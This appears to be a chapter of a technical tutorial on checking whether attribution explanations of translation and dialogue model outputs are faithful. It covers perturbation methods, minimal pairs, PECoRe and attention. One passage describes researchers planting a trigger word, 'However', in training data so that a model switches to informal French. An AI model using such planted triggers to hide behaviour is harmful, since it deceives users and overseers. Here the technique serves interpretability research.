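SOCRAT only records whether a token appears. If a change to the question lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, a system that always picks the most likely token will still output it, and SOCRAT will miss the effect. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can measure the effect directly. Tuan and colleagues do this in LERG (local explanation of response generation).

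The main version of LERG adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Each player receives the average of what they add to the possible teams of other players. In LERG the players are the tokens of the message, and the score of input token xᵢ for reply token yⱼ is

Φᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σ [ln P(yⱼ | x̃ ∪ {xᵢ}, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − ln P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)]

The sum runs over m randomly chosen partial messages x̃ that lack xᵢ. Suppose someone asks "Would you like some tea?" and the reply is "No, thanks". Adding "like" to one partial message raises the probability of "thanks" from 0.1 to 0.4, and adding it to another raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 (these numbers are also invented). The logarithms rise by 1.39 and 0.69, so the score is their average, 1.04. On average, "like" makes "thanks" about 2.8 times as likely.

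Tuan and colleagues show that the scores approximately add up to ln P(y | x) − ln P(y), the change the whole message makes to the log-probability of the reply. This sum could help with stock replies such as "I don't know". If the reply is about as probable without the message as with it, the sum will be near zero, whatever the individual scores are.

LERG's formula holds the earlier reply tokens fixed, while SOCRAT runs the system again from the start, so the two can give different results. For the translation "Das Ufer war steil", LERG might give the English word "bank" a low score for "Ufer" because most of the word's influence would appear in its score for "Das". SOCRAT would count both effects when "Ufer" disappears from the new translation.

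A second version of LERG builds on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input. This version fits a linear regression to the ratio of a token's probability after the input change to its probability before.

### LERG's experiments explain the human reply

Tuan and colleagues used the human reply from the dataset as y in their experiments, because a generated reply is just one sample from many possible ones and because errors build up as a model writes. LERG as tested therefore explains how strongly the model would support the human's reply, which may have nothing in common with the model's own reply.

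Suppose a system answers "How do I get to the station?" with "I'm fine, thanks." The explanation would show which words in the question make a human's reply giving directions more probable, but not why the model wrote "fine". In daily use, there is also no human reply to explain. One could use the model's own reply as y in the formula, but the published results do not show how well that works.

The experiments used a GPT model and DialoGPT, both trained further on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. For each explanation, the researchers changed the message in 1,000 ways, never altering more than half its tokens at once. To test the scores, they first removed the top-ranked tokens and measured how much less probable the human reply became. They then kept only those tokens and measured how probable the reply remained. The Shapley version of LERG did 12.8% better than its ordinary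 counterpart on the first test and 5.1% better on the second. The regression version beat LIME by 2.2% and 3.4%.

With the right share of tokens, the model gave the human reply a higher probability when it saw only the selected words than when it saw the whole message. This is less surprising because LERG selects words by how much they raise the probability of the human reply, which is also what the test measures. The test shows that the scores summarise the model's behaviour well, but only for a reply the model may never have produced.

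In a user study, workers saw only the top 20% of a message's tokens and had to pick the right reply from four candidates. The study covered 200 conversations, with three workers for each conversation and method. These were the results:

| How the visible tokens were selected | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| LERG, Shapley version | 56.03% |
| Ordinary Shapley variant | 53.65% |
| LERG, regression version | 47.97% |
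| LIME | 46.37% |
| Gradients inside the network | 42.52% |
| At random | 36.15% |
| Attention | 34.75% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. A worker who sees only "roses" and "cost" can pick "They are only $20 a dozen" without knowing anything about the model, so the study measures how informative the words are to people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Tuan and colleagues advise using the explanations as a reference without relying on them fully.

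### What to put in place of a word

The simplest change is to delete a word, but deletion often leaves the sentence ungrammatical. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) compares deletion with replacement by another word of the same part of speech, which changes the meaning but keeps the grammar intact. On Chinese-English translation, both reduced quality more when applied to words with high importance scores than to random words. Changing five words picked by the best method for scoring importance gave a BLEU score more than 4 points lower than changing five random words. So the choice between deletion and replacement may matter little on average, but it can still matter for a single sentence.

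Another common choice is a mask, a special token that stands for a hidden word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), for example, replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask. The paper acknowledges that every way of hiding an input has a weakness, but argues that masking a word removes its meaning without making the input unnatural.

That claim needs checking for each model, because a bad filler can ruin the measurement. *OmniTrace* (2026), a study of models that handle text, images, audio and video, hid passages of text by giving every token in them the same average embedding. Hiding one random passage this way lowered the output's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, which makes each token about five and a half times less likely, and the drop was the same whichever passage was hidden. With blank tokens, the drop was 0.03 nats, or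 about 3%. The average embedding was so unlike normal text that the test measured the damage done by the filler. On audio and video, the two fillers gave similar results. Before trusting a filler, an investigator can use it to hide something irrelevant and see whether the output changes.

SOCRAT's autoencoder tried to avoid such damage by writing whole new sentences. It produced variants close to the original, like "Students said they looked forward to his history," and others further away, like "What having they: visit to his language?" The German speaker had instructions to translate word for word wherever a sentence made no sense, but a machine has no such instructions, and its output for nonsense may reveal little about how it handled the real sentence. If all the variants stay close to the original, though, many of the original's words are rarely missing, and the scores for those words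 remain uncertain.

### What has replaced the autoencoder

Masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, replaced the autoencoder for much of this work. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) used one such model, Google's BERT, to swap one word at a time for another of the same part of speech. BERT takes the surrounding sentence into account, so the results are more realistic than if words were chosen only for having similar vectors.

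Dinh and Niehues (2023), in *Perturbation-based QE*, built an explanation method for translation on this idea. For English to German, they hide each content word in turn and have a similar model, RoBERTa, suggest 30 replacements. They translate all 30 versions, align them with the original translation and look at each original German word:

- If it stays the same in more than 95% of the versions, the English word had no influence on it.
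- If it is different in nearly every version, it is simply the translation of the replaced word.
- If it switches between a few forms, the English word influenced it.

When "My friend has a Ph.D. degree, and now she is a professor" is translated into German, the word "Freundin" (a female friend) should depend on "friend" for its meaning and on "she" for its gender. It would be suspicious if changing "degree" also changed "Freundin". Dinh and Niehues label a German word as bad if more than two English words influence it, not counting the one it translates. This rule suits translation but not most dialogue, and like token probabilities, it cannot detect omissions.

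Some methods that measure changes in the explained model's probabilities also use masked language models to choose replacement tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent as replacing each token with plausible alternatives and measuring how much the probability of the next token changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares ReAgent, which gets its alternatives from RoBERTa, with a cruder method that replaces whole sentences with end-of-text tokens.

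More recently, researchers have asked a large language model to rewrite the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as a person's age or wealth, and suggest other values for each. GPT-4o then edits the question so that one concept changes, or can no longer be inferred, while everything else stays the same. This can alter an idea that several words express, which deleting words one by one cannot do. The rewriting model makes mistakes, so someone should read the variants before using them.

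Their results show that one kind of change can reveal an effect that another misses. One question asks which of two volunteers at a bake sale is generally incompetent, a rich man who was checking the oven or a low-income man who was asking for help with the measurements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. With all mention of wealth removed, both often chose the man who asked for help, which showed that mentioning wealth at all had made them more cautious. Swapping the two men's wealth tested whether it mattered which man was rich. Both models still mostly declined to choose, but GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man who asked for help.

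Replacements can also be too similar. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, swap each token for its nearest neighbours in a space of word meanings to measure the effect of the smallest possible change. In "The bank was steep, so we stayed in the boat", the nearest neighbour of "boat" might be "ship". The bank would still be a riverbank, so the translation would still contain "Ufer", and "boat" would seem not to matter. Replacing it with "car" would test whether it does. A masked model has the same weakness if it produces only words that suit a river.

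Simple masks are still useful, as the 2026 work on prompt sensitivity shows. They take little compute, are easy to repeat, and do not depend on a second model's predictions of likely words.

### How many variants to make

By default, LIME makes thousands of variants of an input, however short it is, and runs the model on each one. This is slow and can be expensive with a commercial system. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that ties the number of variants to the length of the input and explains the output that the model actually gave. One version makes, for example, ten variants per unit of text and changes only a few units at a time. It can start with whole sentences and then break only the most important ones into phrases or words.

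For a 20-word sentence, removing one word at a time takes 20 runs, trying ten variants of each word takes 200, and the method of Dinh and Niehues takes 300 if half the words are content words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared some of these options on summaries and question answering. They removed up to 20% of the text, starting with the parts each explanation ranked highest, and scored the explanation by how far the probability of the original output fell. For summaries of news articles by a small model, MExGen's regression scored 14.7, removing one unit at a time scored 14.1, and an existing Shapley program scored 10.7. For question answering, the scores were 61.2, 59.9 and 59.4, in the same order.

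Removing one unit at a time is therefore a sensible first step, at least on those tasks. The gap was wider for a larger summarising model, at 21.3 against 18.4. The researchers did not test translation or dialogue.

A system that picks its tokens at random must also be run repeatedly on the same input, since its output can change even when the input doesn't. Matton and colleagues collect 50 answers to each version of a question. They found that estimating each effect separately would still be too noisy, so they pool data from many questions in a Bayesian regression, which assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. Someone with a single doubtful reply has no data from other questions to pool and will need more runs.

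A direct way to test whether an explanation rests on enough evidence is to make new random changes to the input and see whether the scores predict their effects. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* calls the average squared error of these predictions "infidelity".

### Words that belong together

If every variant either keeps both "What" and "you" or loses both, a regression cannot separate their effects and will divide the credit between them according to its prior. To separate them, the investigator has to add variants that contain only one of the two. A token that appears in every variant is also a problem. SOCRAT's published formula has no constant term, so such a token acts as the constant, and the token's score partly reflects how common the output token is in general.

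Having a language model rewrite the input does not remove the difficulty. Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails because two concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several concepts at once.

Changing several words at once also helps when either "steep" or "boat" is enough to produce "Ufer", because changing only one of them would have little effect. Suppose the probability of "Ufer" is 0.9 with either word or both, and 0.3 with neither. If "boat" is present, adding "steep" changes nothing. If "boat" is missing, adding "steep" raises the log-probability by ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. A Shapley-style score averages the two, which gives 0.55, and "boat" gets the same. Both words now show up as important, but the investigator still has to look at the individual variants to see that either one would have been enough.

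### Outputs that change only in wording

SOCRAT counts a token as lost if the system replaces it with a synonym. For example, if the original reply is "I don't know" and a variant of the question gets "No idea", SOCRAT counts "know" as lost, although the answer is the same. Using the probability of the original reply instead does not solve this, because that probability also falls when "No idea" becomes more likely.

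Rauba and colleagues therefore sample several outputs for the original input and measure how similar their meanings are, which shows how much the output varies by chance. They then change a token, sample outputs for the new input, and measure how similar those are to the original ones. If the similarity drops by more than chance would explain, the changed token mattered. In their medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, so a plain ranking would have highlighted words without good evidence that they mattered.

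They also compared the word rankings of seven language models on one medical prompt. The rankings had little in common, with a correlation of at most 0.44 between any two models. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but it is a reason not to explain one system's output by running tests on another.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) combines such a comparison with a regression like SOCRAT's. The regression still takes as input the tokens that each variant keeps, but it predicts how far the whole distribution of outputs moves. Each input token gets one score for the entire output, so the scores don't show which output words a token affects.

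Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several ways to measure how much an output changed. They recommend using the log-probability of the original output when it is available. Otherwise, BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, gave the explanations most similar to those based on log-probability. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought the explanations based on BERTScore were more faithful. The automated tests had not shown this advantage, and the researchers note that the survey measured only how faithful the explanations seemed to people.

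Similarity scores can be misleading for translation, because two German sentences that differ only in "nicht" may get a high score even though they contradict each other. If the doubt is about one specific point, such as a negation, an investigator can read the 50 or 100 new translations, mark whether each one expresses the negation in any wording, and use those marks in the regression instead of SOCRAT's test for an exact token.

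## Checking whether a correct-looking output has a good reason behind it

In German, "The lamp didn't fit in the box because it was too big" is "Die Lampe passte nicht in den Karton, weil sie zu groß war". The pronoun "sie" is right because "it" means the lamp, and "Lampe" is feminine. If "it" meant the box, the pronoun would be "er", because "Karton" is masculine. Suppose an attribution method highlights "lamp" and "big" as the words that led a system to write "sie". A person would rely on the same two words, but a system that translates every "it" as "sie" would produce the same sentence, and so would one that always matches the pronoun to the first noun.

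The highlighting can't be checked against the model's true reason, because there is no record of that reason. Checking it against the output doesn't work either, because models can reach the same answer from different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, gave several models yes/no questions and removed one sentence at a time from the prompt to see which sentences mattered. Every pair of models agreed less on which sentences mattered than on the answers. The median agreement score for the sentences was 0.451, and the highest was 0.826, between two closely related versions of Llama. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. These results are evidence against that assumption.

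Readers of a translation also know which words correspond. Highlighting that links "Lampe" to "lamp" and "Karton" to "box" looks right, but a program could produce it from a bilingual dictionary without running the translation system. Researchers have often used such word pairings to judge how plausible an attribution is. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pairings only approximate how a translation model works and may not match how information flows inside it.

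Unlike a wrong output, a correct one gives the investigator no reason to distrust a neat explanation. The tests below are meant to expose bad cues by creating cases where relying on them leads to a wrong output.

### Planting a cue

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola created the missing record themselves. French has an informal "you", "tu", and a formal one, "vous". They took about 6,000 English-French sentence pairs with informal French and put the word "However" in front of each English sentence. They then added a million pairs with no "however" in the English and trained a translation model on the mixture. In this training data, "However" always came with informal French, although the word has nothing to do with how well two people know each other.

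Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then gave the model "However, you might think this is good". It wrote "Tu peux penser qu'il est bon que tu", followed by a placeholder for an unknown word. The ending is faulty, but "tu" is a normal translation of "you" and would not make a reader suspicious. Using SOCRAT, their method of changing the input and recording which output words disappear, they found a strong link from "However" to "tu" and "peux", but no such link between "you" and the second "tu". When they removed "However", the model switched to the formal register.

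This is the best evidence that SOCRAT can find a bad reason behind an acceptable word, because the researchers knew the answer beforehand. But the cue they planted was very easy to find, since it was a single word that was always in the same place and never gave the wrong signal. A shortcut learned from ordinary text may involve several words and have exceptions. Someone would have to plant many cues, including some that go with informal French in, say, only 60% of cases, and count how many SOCRAT recovers to find out how weak a cue it can detect.

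Planting a cue also requires training a model, so it tests the explanation method, not the explanation of a particular output from a commercial system. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola faced this limit when they studied Microsoft's Azure translator. They gave it English sentences that left a person's gender open but needed a gendered word in French. Azure tended to choose the masculine for doctors and professors and for people described as smart or talented. It chose the feminine for charming or compassionate dancers and nurses. SOCRAT linked "charming" to "danseuse" (a female dancer) and "doctor" to "ce" (the masculine "this"), and the researchers thought grammar did not explain links this strong.

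Grammar could explain one of these links. "Médecin", the usual French word for a doctor, is traditionally masculine even when the doctor is a woman, and "ce" has to agree with it. Any variant without "doctor" would probably lose both French words. The link from "charming" to "danseuse" is more suspicious, because an adjective should not affect whether a dancer is translated as a woman. For comparison, the researchers used a plural sentence that needed no choice of gender, and its links between distant words were much weaker. That supports their reading, but the plural sentence differed in other ways too. There is no planted cue to check against, so the direct test would be to replace only "charming" with "talented" and see whether "danseuse" becomes "danseur".

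### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping only them

To test LERG, Tuan and colleagues removed the top-ranked words and then kept only those. The same two steps can check any highlighting, and each has its own measure. For an output y, an input x and the highlighted words r,

comprehensiveness = P(y | x) − P(y | x without r)

sufficiency gap = P(y | x) − P(y | r alone)

Suppose the invented system gives "sie" a probability of 0.80 for the full sentence about the lamp. Without "lamp" and "big", the probability is 0.30, and with those two words alone it is 0.70. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and the sufficiency gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a small gap, so this one seems to do well.

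The result does not show that both words matter. If removing "lamp" alone also lowers the probability to 0.30, "big" may have done nothing except make the highlighting look sensible. The investigator should therefore also remove each highlighted word separately. Removing two other content words gives a useful comparison. If removing those lowers the probability to 0.35, removing any two content words would cause most of the 0.50 drop.

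In translation, the German words the model has already written can also hide the influence of the English, as "Das" did with "Ufer". If the investigator deletes "lamp" but keeps "Die Lampe", the model can still get the gender from those German words.

Longer outputs need a different measure because a model can express the same content in many ways. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the two measures to whole sentences. A model writes one new text from the highlighted passages alone and another from everything except those passages. A second model then scores whether each new text implies or contradicts the original sentence. In tests on biographies, removing the passages had a limited effect with every attribution method, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. So if a dialogue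 system gives the same correct reply with and without a passage in the conversation, the passage may have been irrelevant, or the system may have learned the fact in training.

The main objection to all such tests is that cut-up text, like a badly chosen filler, can do damage of its own. "Lamp big" is unlike anything in the model's training data, so its strangeness alone may lower the probability of "sie". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this objection into its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions:

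- The attribution scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance.
- Those changes must be of a kind for which the developers have trained the model.

By this definition, ordinary removal tests fail the second condition. Gradient-based methods fail the first because they measure the effect of a tiny change in a word's numerical representation, which may not predict the effect of removing the whole word.

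One reply to this objection is to train the model on incomplete inputs, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. Another, known as Remove and Retrain, is to train a new model on data that lack the highlighted parts. Both methods change the model being explained, and a developer can use them but someone with a doubtful translation from a commercial service cannot. An outsider can instead replace a word with one that fits naturally, or compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a similar word. If removing "lamp" lowers the probability of "sie" far more than removing "box" does, the strangeness of the incomplete input is unlikely to be the only cause. The objection therefore weakens absolute figures more than it weakens careful comparisons within one sentence.

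Comparisons between attribution methods can also be unfair when a test keeps more of the input for one method than for another. This can happen when the test keeps each word to a degree that depends on its score. Suppose one method gives ten words 0.9 each, while another gives 0.9 to one word and 0.1 to the other nine. The test keeps the equivalent of 9 words for the first method and 1.8 for the second, so the first will seem to have found better evidence merely because it left more of the sentence intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tries to correct this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of the input.

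### Changing the fact that should decide the output

A more direct test than highlighting is to change the fact that should determine the output and check whether the output changes to match. In the sentence about the lamp, that fact is what "it" refers to. Replacing "lamp" with "radio", which is neuter in German, should change "sie" to "es". Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the box, so the pronoun should be "er". The table shows what two invented systems that choose pronouns in the wrong way would output.

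| English sentence | Correct pronoun | System that always writes "sie" | System that refers to the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp didn't fit in the box because it was too big | sie | sie | sie |
| The radio didn't fit in the box because it was too big | es | sie | es |
| The lamp didn't fit in the box because it was too small | er | sie | sie |

Both systems translate the original sentence correctly. Changing the noun shows the flaw in the system that always writes "sie", but only changing "big" to "small" shows the flaw in the other. All three sentences are ordinary English, so the objection to cut-up inputs does not apply.

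A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the fact that decides the correct output. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* to test translation from English into Italian, where a job title usually has a masculine and a feminine form. They changed the pronoun and checked the noun, the reverse of the lamp example. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the librarian should be "la bibliotecaria", but changing "she" to "he" should make it "il bibliotecario". They counted a pair as correct only if the system got both versions right, because a system that always writes "la bibliotecaria" gets one right without using the pronoun.

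The original study tested three encoder-decoder systems. A follow-up, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), added three decoder-only models of 7 billion parameters: Llama 2; TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on translation data; and TowerInstruct, which was also trained to follow translation instructions. The follow-up also tested the three new models on sentences with "they", to see which gender each model used when the English did not specify one.

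| System | Correct gender, single sentences | Both versions of a pair correct | Masculine when the English has "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | not measured |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | not measured |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | not measured |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Scores are bound to drop somewhat from single sentences to pairs, because a mistake in either sentence makes the pair wrong. Llama 2 got 64.8% of the sentences right when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job and 40.1% when it did not. If these results were independent, it would have got about 26% of the pairs right. It got half that, as expected of a system that often writes the same form whatever the pronoun is. Only about one in five of its correct translations in the stereotypical cases came with a correct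 translation of the other version.

The software used to detect the Italian noun's gender could not detect one in 9% to 13% of the decoder-only models' translations, and the researchers counted those as errors. The models are also small and no longer new. ChatGPT has made gender errors too. The 2026 paper opens with two of its translations from September 2025, in which a male housekeeper became "la governante" (feminine) and a female farmer became "il contadino" (masculine), but two examples can't show how often a current system makes such errors.

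A single fact seldom decides the reply in dialogue, but a tester can change the question so that the reply no longer fits. The subtitle system that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained answered "Perhaps have we met before?" with "I don't think so". A tester could ask "Where have we met before?" instead. If the system still wrote "I don't think so", its reply probably didn't depend on the kind of question asked. An investigator can test a reasoning trace in the same way, by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

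### Finding the words that depend on context

Minimal pairs work when the investigator already knows which word to examine and what should decide it. In a longer text, almost any word might depend on an earlier sentence. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called PECoRe that searches for such words and for the cues behind them. It has four steps:

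1. Translate the sentence together with the sentences before it.
2. Give the model the same translation without the earlier sentences, and record how the probabilities change at each token.
3. Flag the tokens with an unusually large change, for example one standard deviation above the average for that text.
4. For each flagged token, find the token that the model would have preferred without the context. Use gradients to score how much each context word favoured the actual token over this alternative.

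In one example from the PECoRe paper, a model translates a question into French as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" with the context and "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?" without it. Both ask whether some people are at the hotel, but "elles" is feminine and "ils" is masculine. If the model has to begin with "Sont-" without the context, it continues with "ils". PECoRe therefore gives a contrastive explanation of why the model generated "elles" rather than "ils".

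The measure of change that worked well across their tests was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the whole range of possible next tokens:

D = Σ P_with(v) ln [P_with(v) / P_without(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In an invented example with only two options, "elles" has a probability of 0.7 with the context and 0.2 without it, and "ils" has the remaining probability in each case. Then D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58 nats. For a token such as "hôtel", whose probability hardly depends on the earlier sentences, D would be close to 0.

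Before applying PECoRe, Sarti and colleagues ran a simpler check that shows how often a correct word may not need its supposed reason. They trained English-French models to use earlier sentences, then translated test passages with and without them. The words in question were pronouns and ambiguous nouns that should depend on the context. These are the results for the larger of their two OPUS-MT models:

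| Test set | Correct with context | Correct only with context | Correct without it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in film subtitles | 83% | 58% | 25% |
| Pronouns in hand-written examples | 68% | 31% | 37% |
| Word choice in hand-written examples | 38% | 10% | 28% |

For word choice, the model did not need the context for nearly three quarters of its correct translations. Sarti and colleagues found that these translations matched the model's defaults, such as a masculine pronoun or the most common sense of a word. Someone relying on accuracy alone would credit the model with understanding the context in all of these cases. The correct word is not evidence that the model used the context, although it may have done so, since the context and the default can each be enough to produce the same word.

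They then compared the words and cues that PECoRe picked out with those that people had marked. This measures plausibility, and the results varied widely between examples. The first half of PECoRe is more likely to be faithful, because it removes the context and observes what changes. The cues in the second half come from gradients, so an investigator should confirm each one by changing it.

Sarti and colleagues ran PECoRe on ordinary encyclopedia text and found the model relying on context in ways that no test set would have covered. In one passage, a mob of market women forces a king and a princess back to Paris, and the next sentence says that "they" travelled in a carriage. Without the context, the model wrote the correct "ils", which French uses for a mixed group. With the context, it wrongly wrote the feminine "elles", which PECoRe traced to the market women.

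In another case, a model translating into Turkish chose "rotasyon" for a star's rotation, and PECoRe traced the choice to the same word in the previous sentence. That is a good reason, because a text should use its terms consistently. However, the context also changed the word for "star" in the same translation, from the Turkish "yıldız" to the Azerbaijani "ulduz". The model probably copied "ulduz" from the translation of the previous sentence, which already contained it. PECoRe did not flag this word, because the researchers had raised the threshold to two standard deviations to focus on the clearest cases. A high threshold leaves fewer flagged words to check, but the investigator may then see a good use of the context and miss a bad one a few words later.

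### Whether attention can confirm an explanation

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights are a good way to check an explanation. Their appeal is that the model uses them in its computation. Manna and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) for the dispute, but still examine attention because it gives a direct view of how words interact.

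The disagreement is partly about what would count as evidence. Suppose an investigator can substitute very different weights without changing the output. A sceptic would conclude that the original weights do not explain the output. A defender could reply that the model used the original weights, and that they are still relevant even though others would have produced the same output.

A word with a large attention weight may also contribute little to the output, because the model multiplies each weight by a list of numbers that represents the word's content, and those numbers can be small. For example, a full stop with a weight of 0.8 and content of size 0.1 contributes 0.08, while "lamp" with a weight of 0.2 and content of size 2 contributes 0.40. In a network with many layers, the state at "box" may also contain information about "lamp" from an earlier layer, so attention to that position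 may not be attention to "box" alone.

In the follow-up by Manna and colleagues, more attention to a pronoun did not always come with more correct translations. In one part of the network, attention from the Italian job title to a feminine pronoun averaged 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Attention rose most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, yet the share of correct pairs slipped from 13.1% to 12.3%. That share then tripled in TowerInstruct, where attention rose only a little. The researchers suggest that TowerBase had learned to pick up the pronoun but did not yet use it in its output. They measured attention only on pairs that the models translated correctly, and describe this evidence as correlational.

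For translation, the strongest result in favour of attention comes from Nourbakhsh and colleagues. They used eight methods to compute attribution maps for the translations of an existing model, the teacher. They then trained a small new model, the student, with the maps fed into its attention. If a map captures how the teacher linked source and translation, it should help the student reproduce the teacher's output. For German to English with Marian-MT as the teacher, the student's BLEU score against the teacher's translations was 54.6 without a map, 75.4 with attention maps, and 74.2 with Value Zeroing, which blanks out a word's contribution and measures the change. The weakest method, GradientSHAP, reached 59.7.

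Attention did less well with mBART as the teacher. For every word of the translation, mBART's attention put the most weight on the last source token. Three of the four ways of feeding these attention maps to the student lowered its German-to-English score, which was measured against human references this time.

Even the good result is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated each map with the finished translation already known, so a map can pass on information about the translation as well as about the teacher's reasons. They also found that how much a map helped correlated strongly (0.88 to 0.97) with how easily another network of the same type could reproduce its top three source words. The test may therefore favour maps in a form that attention can use, which would give attention maps an advantage whether or not they are faithful.

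Other comparisons rank attention near the bottom. *Noiser* (2025) scored attribution methods on six decoder-only models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On one of its tasks, attention in the last layer averaged 0.47, compared with 3.01 for hiding one part of the input at a time. In Sarti and colleagues' experiments, the single best part of the attention mechanism matched human cues fairly well when the researchers supplied the words to explain, but it lost the most accuracy when PECoRe had to find those words itself. In real use, nobody would know in advance which part was best.

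Attention is therefore too unreliable to settle whether an explanation is true, and how useful it is seems to depend on the model. This matters for SOCRAT because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used attention as confirmation more than once, though they say they show it only for qualitative purposes. They did not need it in the "However" experiment, because they had planted the cue themselves and removing the word changed the register.

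The finding that the reply "I don't know" depended on little except "What" and "you" is less secure, because its main support was that the attention weights matched. That match is some evidence, since one method works from outside the model and the other from inside. A better check would be to keep the two words and change the rest of the question. If the system also answered "I don't know" to "What did you say your name was?", that would support the explanation, while a different answer would count against it.

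### Whether attribution methods agree

Recent work suggests that attribution methods often highlight different words, and that when they agree, the reason can be shared design rather than a correct explanation. The clearest study of this, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), compares 12 methods that attribute outputs to training examples, not to input words. The methods come from four families, such as those that use gradients and those that look for overlapping words. Methods within a family agreed closely, while agreement between families was consistently lower and depended on the task. The researchers trace this to the families defining similarity between texts differently, with word-overlap methods picking up superficial features of the prompts.

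If the same holds for input words, three gradient methods that all highlight "lamp" provide something closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Agreement between a gradient method and a removal test would be more informative, because they depend on different assumptions. Both could still be wrong about whether the reason is a good one.

Published rankings aren't enough to decide which method to trust either. In *Noiser*, the researchers' own method scores highest on the task described above, with an average of 5.07. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, the researchers' own method does best on all 40 tests that delete sentences from the input, with an average improvement of 11%. Both may be real advances, but developers choose which tests to report, and a method can suit one kind of deletion and not another. The rankings can also contain small,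 unnoticed mistakes. For eight of the ten methods in *Noiser*'s table for that task, the scores for the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Testing one explanation of a single doubtful output in two different ways is probably more useful than collecting explanations from ten methods.

### When a faithful explanation reveals a shortcut

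For the invented system that always refers back to the first noun, a faithful explanation of "sie" would highlight "lamp" and leave out "big". Removing "lamp" would sharply lower the probability of "sie", and keeping only "lamp" would preserve most of it. Replacing "lamp" with "radio" would change the pronoun to "es", as it should. The explanation would pass every test of whether it is true, yet the system would still have a bad reason for its correct translation. The missing "big" is the sign of trouble, and an investigator will notice it only by working out beforehand what a good reason would have to include.

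The removal tests can't supply that standard, because they only measure what the model relied on. In the "However" experiment, SOCRAT's explanation scored well because the model did rely on "However". That word is a bad reason to choose "tu" or "vous", because the choice in French depends on who is speaking to whom.

Sometimes the source contains no good reason for the output. An English sentence about a charming dancer may give no hint of the dancer's gender, but French still requires a choice between "danseur" and "danseuse". If a faithful explanation showed that the system chose "danseuse" because of the word "charming", replacing that cue with a masculine default would not be an improvement. The system would need more context, or it would have to offer both forms.

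Minimal pairs come closest to testing the reason behind an output, but they cover only the alternatives someone has thought of. For example, Manna and colleagues check the gender of only one person in each sentence. A system that made everybody feminine whenever "she" appeared could pass, so a thorough tester would also check that the other person's gender stayed the same.

One failed pair shows that a system doesn't always follow the right fact, but showing that it rarely fails takes many successful pairs. If a system gets 20 out of 20 randomly chosen pairs right, its true failure rate on such pairs could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would have to get about 300 pairs right in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to sentences like those in the test.

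## Explaining a wrong translation

When a translation is wrong, the investigator can usually say what the system should have written. That makes an error easier to explain than a correct translation, because "why did it write this?" becomes "why did it write this and not that?" After checking that the mistake is not already in the source, the investigator can work in four steps:

1. Name the error. It may be the wrong sense of a word, an omission, an addition, the wrong language, or text that is detached from the source.
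2. Locate it by finding the first token at which the output departs from a correct translation.
3. State the correct alternative, keeping the rest of the wording as close to the output as possible.
4. Propose a cause, change only that, and see whether the error goes away.

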